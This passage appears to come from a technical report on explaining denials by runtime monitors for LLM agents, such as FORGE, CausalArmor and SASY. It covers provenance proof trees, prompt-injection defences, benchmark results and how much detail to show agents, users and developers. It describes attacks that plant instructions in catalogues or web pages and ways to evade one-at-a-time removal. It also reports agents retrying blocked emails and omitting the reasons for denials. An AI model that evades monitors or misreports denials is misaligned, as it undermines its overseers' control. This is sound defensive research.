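*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits a run after it finishes. It compares both wording and meaning, so it can follow text that the agent has paraphrased or saved in memory and retrieved later. A separate analysis looks for content that affected the agent's actions without appearing in the output, as in the withdrawn product example.

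These estimates should not replace FORGE's edges when the monitor decides whether to block an action. A method that misses 13 per cent of sources would sometimes miss the one that should trigger the block, and the monitor would let the action through. But the estimates can help choose among explanations. If r2 scores much higher than r1, the search for a minimal set of events can try removing r1 first, so that the explanation names r2.

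### Removing text and running the model again

Kim and colleagues measure influence by removing part of the context. Their system, CausalArmor, runs when an agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending an email. For a context C and a proposed action Y, the influence of a part X is:

```
influence(X) = log P(Y | C) - log P(Y | C without X)
```

If the action becomes 30 times less likely without the user's request, the request has an influence of about 3.4, using natural logarithms. If the action becomes only 5 per cent less likely without r1, r1 has an influence of about 0.05. By default, CausalArmor intervenes when any untrusted part has more influence than the user's request. It cleans that part, hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and has the agent choose its action again.

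Commercial models often do not provide the probabilities this calculation needs, so a smaller open model estimates them. This model can process the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. Kim and colleagues judged the smaller models by how many attacks the whole system stopped, and found that those with more than 12 billion parameters were nearly as good as the ideal. The researchers did not separately check whether the estimates were right for each message.

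In one test of CausalArmor, from the DoomArena benchmark, an attacker reads the conversation and plants instructions in a shop's product catalogue. For an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71.0 per cent of its tasks with CausalArmor and 73.6 per cent without it, and took 1.38 times as long with it.

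Removing one part at a time can miss shared influence. If r1 and r2 give the same information, the model still has it when either one is removed, so both may score close to zero. Responsibility scores deal with the same problem among facts by removing other facts before testing the one being scored. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit one-at-a-time removal by spreading an instruction over several pages.

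*AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, reruns the agent's decision under four conditions. Each condition pairs the user's real request or a fixed substitute with the original tool result or a cleaned version. If the agent still proposes the email when the substitute doesn't ask for one, but stops when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result probably prompted the email. The reruns have no side effects. Since a model's output varies, each condition needs several reruns. Five per condition would mean up to 20 for one decision.

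Because of this variation, a different action in a rerun does not prove that the removed text mattered. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's action with "shadow" actions from reruns and can use a language model to judge whether they match. Under its instructions, the judge should also allow a different action that is a clearly logical step towards the user's goal. This avoids needless blocks, but the untrusted text may still have influenced an approved action.

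### Removing a fact and removing an event

The earlier search for a minimal set of events removed r1 only from the database. A real run without r1 would have gone differently, because the sub-agent found r2 through a link on that page.

| What we remove | What stays the same | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r1 and its facts, from the database | All other recorded events | The denial remains, because r2 has its own untrusted label |
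| The text of r1, from the model's context | r2, r3 and everything the agents wrote before m4 | The model may write a different m4 |
| r1, from the run | Only what happened before the sub-agent opened r1 | The sub-agent does not reach r2 through r1 |

Query provenance answers only the first of these questions, exactly and with one evaluation of the rules. But the answer could lead a user to think that avoiding r1 would have made no difference, when avoiding r1 might have kept both pages out of the run. The repair {u1, u2} needs two changes to the database, while a single change to the run could have the same effect. The record cannot show whether the agent would then have used only the file, found another untrusted page, or done something else.

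CausalArmor and AgentSentry change the context of one decision, as in the second row. This leaves r1's earlier effects in place, including the discovery of r2. The agent's reasoning can also preserve an instruction after its source is removed, so CausalArmor hides that reasoning. When Kim and colleagues turned this step off, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent.

To answer the third question, a developer would have to restart the agent several times from a point before it opened r1, using tools that cannot cause real effects. Web pages may have changed since the original run. The result would still be only a probability for runs of this kind.

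### When a leaf is a model's judgement

FORGE's rules can call a language model. Palumbo and colleagues use such a rule in OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, to stop an assistant from revealing why its user is busy. When a manager's agent asks about the user's availability, the rule has a model check whether the proposed reply gives reasons, such as a medical appointment or a family event. If the model answers yes, the monitor denies the reply.

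The proof tree for this denial ends at "the model answered yes". If the reply says only that the user is free "after the Friday deadline", the model might mistake the deadline for a reason. The tree would then look just as complete as one for a reply that mentions a doctor, and the rules would have been applied correctly, but the model's answer would be wrong. If the model instead misses a reason, there is no denial to explain. Palumbo and colleagues note that such a miss would be a privacy breach, and that nobody has yet established how often these checks fail under attack.

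Coarse edges spread the effects of these errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 5 per cent of harmless pages as untrusted, and an agent reads 30 harmless pages. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false label is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A single false label taints every later message written with that page in context. The explanation helps here because it identifies the page whose label the developer should check.

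A system should therefore mark such leaves as judgements, so that readers don't mistake them for recorded events. It can also ask the model to quote the words that led to its answer. A text search can confirm that those words are in the reply, and a person can then decide whether "Friday deadline" is a reason. The quoted words don't prove how the model reached its answer, but they let a person see the error.

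Dependency edges need the same marking if a model chose them. When RTBAS's judge decides that m4 depends on r2 and not on r1, the presence of edge d3 and the absence of d2 are both judgements. Wrongly omitting an edge is more dangerous than wrongly including one, because an omission can prevent a denial, and then there is no explanation in which someone could notice the error.

### Explaining the monitor or explaining the model

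These explanations may mislead people about causes. A reader who sees r1 in an explanation may report it as the source of an attack, or avoid it next time, although the model ignored it. Calling the edges "dependencies" makes this misreading more likely. FORGE's feedback for the data-leak policy goes further and describes the data as "influenced by untrusted input", which the edges cannot establish.

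The explanation accounts for the monitor's decision. The monitor does not examine the model's reasoning and would have blocked a5 whether or not m4 used r1, so even a perfect account of that reasoning would not tell a user why the email did not go out. The email was blocked because the model wrote it with both an untrusted page and a sensitive file in its context.

This reply is convincing as long as the explanation is limited to what the record supports. "The model had r1 in its context when it wrote m4" is accurate, but "r1 influenced the email" needs separate evidence. The policy is meant to stop harmful influence, so a developer will often want that evidence, for example to learn whether a block prevented an attack or only interrupted harmless work.

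Query provenance can reduce the number of reruns that investigation needs. In a run of 300 events, testing the influence of each one would take hundreds of reruns. The witnesses for Deny(a5) contain only two untrusted inputs, so the developer can start by removing r1 from the model's context, then r2, then both. The test with both removed is needed because either page alone may be enough to influence the agent.

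## Showing the explanation to the agent, the user and the developer

The agent that proposed a5 needs information about what it may do next. The user wants to know why the email did not go out, and the developer has to decide whether the block was right. The same witnesses can provide the information for all three, but some details that help the developer could do harm if they reached the agent or the user.

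### What current systems return after a denial

When FORGE denies an action, its rule engine returns a trace with the verdict, and the monitor turns the trace into feedback for the agent. Palumbo and colleagues do not specify what the trace contains, but they print the feedback from four deployments.

| Denied action | What the feedback tells the agent to do |
|---|---|
| An external email that combines sensitive data with untrusted input | Do not send email to external addresses |
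| A push with an unscanned edit | Run static analysis on all recent changes |
| A request to the drug-label service without approval | Call the registration tool repeatedly until it grants approval |
| A reply that reveals why someone is busy | Remove all reasons and event names, and give only times |

None of these texts identifies an earlier event, such as the sensitive file or the unscanned edit.

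Policy writers supply such texts as comments above a rule. In PCAS, the first version of FORGE, one comment holds the message, another holds a suggestion, and a third gives a pattern for the tools or web addresses the rule covers. If no rule allows an action, the engine uses the patterns to find rules that might have allowed it and returns their messages. A pattern only roughly indicates why an action was denied. *Policy Walkthrough* has two denial rules with the same pattern for cancelling a reservation, one about missing insurance and one about agents that haven't looked up the booking, so the engine also has to track which rule fired.

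SASY is a policy engine for agents. According to its documentation in *How Enforcement Works*, the agent receives a short JSON object with the verdict, a list of reasons and a list of suggestions, but no facts from the run. The engine also stores every call, verdict and tool result in a dependency graph, which a developer can query to see what data influenced a decision. The graph therefore contains material for a fuller explanation, but the agent does not get it with the denial.

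Amazon's Cedar returns the identifiers of the policies that determined its decision. The list is empty if Cedar denied a request only because no policy permitted it. Invariant Guardrails, a rule checker for agents' message histories, returns the positions in the history that matched a rule.

Open Policy Agent can print a trace of its evaluation. Manetu, whose policy engine runs on Open Policy Agent, shows such traces in its manual. Each line gives a file name, a line number and the kind of step, such as evaluating an expression or going back to try the next element of a set. The trace includes failed attempts, so a reader has to pick out the steps that led to the decision.

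A small personal project comes closer to producing a proof tree. rose-ash's *Commit Graph* (2026) describes an access-control layer in Datalog that can rebuild the proof of a denial by searching the derived facts. The search returns the first proof it finds and has a depth limit in case the rules are circular.

| System | Names the rule? | Names the facts or events? | Gives a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
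| FORGE's feedback | Through a fixed message | Only the blocked action | No |
| SASY's denial | Through a fixed message | No | No |
| Cedar | Yes, by identifier | No | No |
| Invariant Guardrails | Through the rule's message | Yes, as positions in the history | No |
| Open Policy Agent's trace | Yes, by file and line | Yes, among everything it tried | Only mixed with failed attempts |
| rose-ash | Yes | Yes | Yes, the first one found |

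A complete proof may not give a minimal witness, as the redundant condition in the Exposed rule showed. A monitor that starts from a complete proof still has to test whether the verdict depends on each fact in it.

### What FORGE's experiments measure

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. They used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted each task four times with the monitor and four times without it, for 1,968 trials per condition. The agent's prompt included the written policy in both conditions.

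The monitor denied 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 retail trials. The agents still completed 76.5 per cent of the airline trials with denials and 82.4 per cent of the retail trials with denials. To compare these results with unmonitored agents, Palumbo and colleagues divided the combinations of task and model into those with at least one denial in their four monitored trials and those with none.

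| Group | Combinations | Single-trial success, without → with monitor (%) | Success in all four trials, without → with monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, some denial | 33 | 38.6 → 69.7 | 6.1 → 51.5 |
| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 72.6 → 71.8 |
| Retail, some denial | 72 | 74.0 → 82.3 | 48.6 → 66.7 |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5 → 88.8 | 78.1 → 76.7 |

Where the monitor blocked something, single-trial success rose by 31.1 points in the airline tasks and 8.3 points in the retail tasks. Across all combinations, the gains work out to about 7 points for airline and 1 point for retail. The larger figures apply only to tasks in which an agent tried something forbidden, and nobody can identify those tasks before running the agent.

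Both sets of figures combine the effect of blocking with the effect of the feedback. Blocking alone could be enough to pass some tasks. The benchmark scores airline tasks by the final state of the database and by whether the agent told the customer certain facts. If a customer has no right to cancel, a blocked cancellation leaves the database in the correct state, whatever the feedback contains. Of the 93 denied airline calls, 42 concerned eligibility for cancellation.

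After other denials, the agent still has a step to complete. In the retail tasks, the agent made 29 of the denied calls without checking that a product was available, 27 without getting the customer's confirmation, and 18 before the customer had logged in. Blocking these calls doesn't complete the task, so a message that names the missing step is more likely to help.

An earlier experiment with PCAS gives a stronger hint that feedback helps. Across six tasks, monitored agents succeeded in 84 of 90 trials, compared with 43 of 90 for agents with the written policy and no monitor. The monitored agents did not have the policy in their prompts, so a denial was their main way to learn about a rule. In one task, the customer wanted a flight and declined checked bags. Claude Opus 4.5 added bags in four of five trials without the monitor, but made all five bookings correctly with it. A block alone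 would have left the customer without a flight, so the agent must have corrected its call. However, it could have used either the feedback or the customer's own words to do so.

Recovery also depends on whether the policy leaves the agent a permitted way to finish the task. In the drug-label deployment, the feedback named the tool to call, and the agents obtained approval and reached the right answer in all 15 trials. In the AgentDojo tests, with a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results, agents completed only 36 of the 151 attack-free runs in which FORGE's rules about individual arguments refused an action. Under the coarser rules about the whole context, they completed 10 of 287. The coarser rules probably left many agents with no permitted way to do the task, so better wording would not have helped them.

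None of these experiments varies the text of the feedback. To isolate its effect, a researcher could keep the rules the same and give different agents different messages after a block:

- only the word "denied"
- the rule's fixed message
- the fixed message and the events in a minimal explanation
- the fixed message, the events and a permitted next step

Running four trials on each of the 33 airline combinations that had denials would give 132 trials per version. At success rates near 70 per cent, a difference of less than about 11 points between two versions could easily be due to chance, so the researcher would need more trials to detect a small benefit.

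Evidence on human readers comes from conventional access control, where Xu (2017) studied how system administrators resolve access-denied problems. Many of the security misconfigurations in the study came from trial and error, and administrators often granted too much access to get rid of a denial. Xu argues that inadequate feedback is one fundamental reason for this.

The same could happen with agent guardrails. SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a plug-in that checks a coding agent's tool calls against 13 groups of rules, any of which the user can switch off. A user who can't tell why the plug-in blocked a harmless command may switch off the whole group. A user study of guardrail explanations should therefore record both whether people understood a denial and how much protection they removed afterwards.

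### Three explanations of the blocked email

The agent mainly needs to know which repairs are open to it, and for a5 there are very few. Rewording the email won't help, because FORGE will link any new message in the conversation to both pages and the file. Giving the work to a new sub-agent won't help either, since the message with the instructions has the same links. Even a reply from the user would be tainted. The agent could send the email to an internal address instead, but it should not change the recipient without asking. Its explanation could therefore look like this:

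```
{
  "decision": "denied",
  "action": "a5",
  "rule": "external-email-data-leak",
  "sensitive_events": ["r3"],
  "untrusted_events": ["r1", "r2"],
  "instruction": "Do not retry or reword this email, and do not
                  pass it to another agent. Tell the user that the
                  monitor blocked it, and ask how to proceed."
}
```

FORGE's fixed text gives similar advice, and listing the events adds little because the agent can't do anything about them. Naming events is more useful for the blocked push p4. FORGE's text tells the agent to scan all recent changes, but an explanation that names edit e2 and the failed scan f3 would direct the agent to the code that needs fixing.

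An agent may also ignore the instruction. In FORGE's test of the data-leak policy, agents attempted six external emails in five attacked trials, and the monitor blocked all six. At least one trial therefore had more than one attempt. A monitor could stop the run and alert the user after a few identical attempts.

The user's explanation can be two sentences:

> The monitor blocked your email to an outside address because the assistant had a sensitive company file (r3) and two untrusted web pages (r1 and r2) in its context when it wrote the email. You can send this draft to someone inside the company, or start a new conversation and ask for an email that does not use the file.

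A real message would show the file's name and the websites' addresses instead of the labels. The message mentions both pages so that the user doesn't ask for a new version that leaves out only one. It doesn't claim that the pages influenced the email, because the record can't establish that.

Naming the earlier events is especially helpful when the blocked action looks harmless. SASY's plug-in lets a coding agent read a file of passwords but then blocks commands that send data out. The user sees an ordinary network command fail, and the cause is the earlier file read.

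The software should show this explanation to the user directly instead of relying on the agent to relay it. In a sample run in SASY's *Quick Start*, the engine denies a cancellation because the customer has no insurance and is not a gold member. The agent tells the customer only about the insurance. An agent that has read a hostile web page could leave out more or give a false reason.

Some guardrails ask the user to decide. SASY's plug-in does this when the agent tries to download a script from an unknown host and run it immediately. The rule's name would not help the user much, so the message should give the host's address and state that the monitor has not determined whether the host is safe.

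The developer's explanation is the proof tree, with the source of each base fact and a link to the recorded event. The sources and the classifier score below are invented for the example.

```
Deny(a5)                           rule 5
|-- x: ExternalSend(a5)            recipient's domain         [a5]
|-- Tainted(a5)                    rule 2
|   |-- d1: DependsOn(a5, m4)      m4 started the tool call   [m4]
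|   `-- Tainted(m4)                rule 2; two other routes
|       |-- d2: DependsOn(m4, r1)  r1 in the model's context  [r1]
|       `-- Tainted(r1)            rule 1
|           `-- u1: UntrustedInput(r1)
|                                  classifier: 0.60,
|                                  cut-off 0.50               [r1]
`-- HasSecret(a5)                  rule 4
    |-- d1: see above
    `-- HasSecret(m4)              rule 4
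        |-- d4: DependsOn(m4, r3)  r3 in the model's context  [r3]
        `-- HasSecret(r3)          rule 3
            `-- s: SensitiveInput(r3)
                                   file path                  [r3]
```

Each link in square brackets should open the event as the monitor saved it, because the live page or file may have changed. The developer needs the note "two other routes" because correcting this branch might not lift the denial. Clicking the note would show both routes.

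### Tracing a wrong block to its cause

Suppose the user insists that the email was harmless. The developer can check the labels first, then the edges, and then the rules.

The label u1 is a good place to start because its score was only slightly above the cut-off. The developer opens r1 and finds a page from the company's own public help site. Correcting u1 and replaying the run still gives Deny(a5), because r2 has its own label. Page r2 is from the same site and was labelled by the same classifier. The developer adds the site to the list of trusted sources, which removes both labels, and the replay no longer denies the email. This also prevents the same mistake in later runs, which correcting the two facts by hand would not do.

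If the labels are right, the developer checks the edges by opening the saved input that the model received when it wrote m4. If r1 is not in that input, d2 is a recording error. The code that records events can cause such errors. For example, the τ²-Bench software swaps the roles of agent and customer in a list of messages, turning each message into exactly one new message. FORGE therefore links each new message only to its original. If it treated this step like a model call, every new message would appear to depend on the whole list.

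If r1 was in the input but the model didn't use it, the edge is still correct by FORGE's definition. Deleting the edge by hand would weaken the policy, since the developer can't be sure that the model didn't use the page. A safer fix would be to change the agent so that the page's text never enters the model's input, for instance by storing it in a variable as FIDES does.

When every fact in the proof tree is correct and the block is still wrong, the problem is in the rules. Suppose the outside address belongs to the company's auditors, who are allowed to see r3. The Deny rule still fires because it has no condition about who may receive the file. The developer could add an exception for recipients with clearance for every sensitive file involved.

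Palumbo and colleagues give a real example of an overly broad rule. They had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and tested each version in 15 trials. Eight of the 75 trials failed, seven of them on the same task, in which the monitor blocked a cancellation it should have allowed. The main mistake in the translated rules was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation, when the written policy requires one only if the customer is relying on travel insurance.

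A why-not explanation of this denial would end at "no accepted reason". This could mislead a developer into fixing only the code that recognises reasons, which had also failed to match the customer's phrasing. That fix would correct the decision in this conversation but leave the rule too strict for other customers. The hand-written policy also failed to match the phrasing, but it allowed the cancellation because it requires an accepted reason for only one of several ways to qualify. For each missing condition, the developer should therefore ask whether the rule ought to require it.

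The translation process tested the rules by comparing their decisions with a language model's judgements on recorded conversations. It missed the mistake because the model judged all three attempted cancellations in the recordings to be violations, so a rule that denied every cancellation would have passed. A developer who repairs a rule should therefore replay actions that the policy should allow as well as ones it should block.

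*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that looks for such mistakes before deployment. In one translation, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that perform the login, so no conversation could get past this step. The compiler can find this kind of deadlock by examining the rules and tool descriptions.

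Other mistakes show up only in use. Yu and colleagues replay conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task, and count how many of its calls each rule would have refused. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to one tool in these conversations. The same condition would have refused no calls to another tool. The fix was to drop the condition for the first tool and keep it for the second.

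The count from such a replay shows which rule to suspect, and the proof tree of one refused call shows which condition caused the refusal. If many disputed denials depend on labels from the same classifier, the developer can start by checking that classifier.

Some blocks have no proof tree because no rule fired. SASY's plug-in, for example, blocks a tool call if it can't reach its checking service, unless the user has changed that setting. In that case, the message should state that the check did not run, or the developer may spend hours looking for a fault in the policy.

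### What an explanation can give away

The witnesses for Deny(a5) show that r3 is sensitive and that the company distrusts r1 and r2. Some readers may not be entitled to know this. A file's name could reveal a planned merger, for example, and a label could reveal that the company is investigating a supplier.

In Palumbo and colleagues' OpenClaw deployment, showing an agent the full proof could undo another protection. The agent that answers questions about the user's availability doesn't learn who is asking, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to manipulate it. But the rule that blocks an overly detailed reply includes a condition about which agent asked, so returning the whole proof tree to the answering agent would reveal who asked.

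The actual feedback specifies only what the model should remove from its reply. For the second attempt, the model receives this feedback and its rejected reply, but not the calendar entries and messages it used the first time. It can remove details from the reply but cannot look up new ones to add.

Feedback can also reveal how a policy works. An honest user needs to know what would make an action acceptable, but the same information can help someone else evade the rule, and repeated denials reveal more of the rule. The monitor should therefore not return classifier scores, cut-offs or the contents of watch lists to agents or users.

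*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) studies this conflict in conventional access control. Feedback makes a system easier to use, especially when permission depends on circumstances a user may not think of, such as the time of day or the temperature. But unrestricted feedback can expose a confidential policy. The paper presents Know, a system designed to tell users how to get access while respecting limits on disclosure. A meta-policy, which is a separate policy about the access policy, sets those limits.

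Know represents a policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path that ends in "allow" is a combination of conditions that would grant access, and cost functions rank these combinations. For the blocked email, a company could give a low cost to choosing an internal recipient and a high cost to changing the label of r3. The meta-policy could rule out any suggestion that mentions the file to someone without clearance.

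Agents add a problem that these access-control systems did not have, because the model reads the explanation. If the feedback for a5 quoted a suspicious passage from r1, the monitor would put the attacker's text back into the model's context. The model might also give the passage more weight because it came in a message from the monitor. If the system hides untrusted pages from the model, quoting them would defeat the purpose.

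The monitor can keep a web page's instructions out of the explanation it gives the agent by using fixed sentences and identifiers such as r1. It should create the identifiers itself, since whoever wrote the page also chose its title and address, and could have put instructions in either. The developer may need to read the page's text, which the viewer should display as plain text. Any instructions in that text could reach a coding agent if the developer copies the explanation into one for help with the diagnosis.

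These precautions suggest a different level of detail for each reader:

| Information | Agent | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reason for the block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Events involved | Identifiers only | Names the user may see | Links to the saved events |
| Text of untrusted pages | No | No | Yes, as plain text |
| Classifier scores and cut-offs | No | No | Yes |
| Full proof tree | No | No | Yes, within the developer's clearance |
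| Possible repairs | Those the agent may carry out | Those the user may carry out | All |

The monitor can sometimes choose a different witness so that it doesn't have to withhold anything important. In the earlier access-control example, an explanation based on r2 kept the secret list hidden. Choosing a different witness doesn't help with s, the label of the sensitive file, because every witness of Deny(a5) contains it, so a user who isn't allowed to know that r3 is sensitive cannot receive a complete explanation. The monitor can give that user a general message and a reference number, which a colleague with clearance can use to open the full proof tree.
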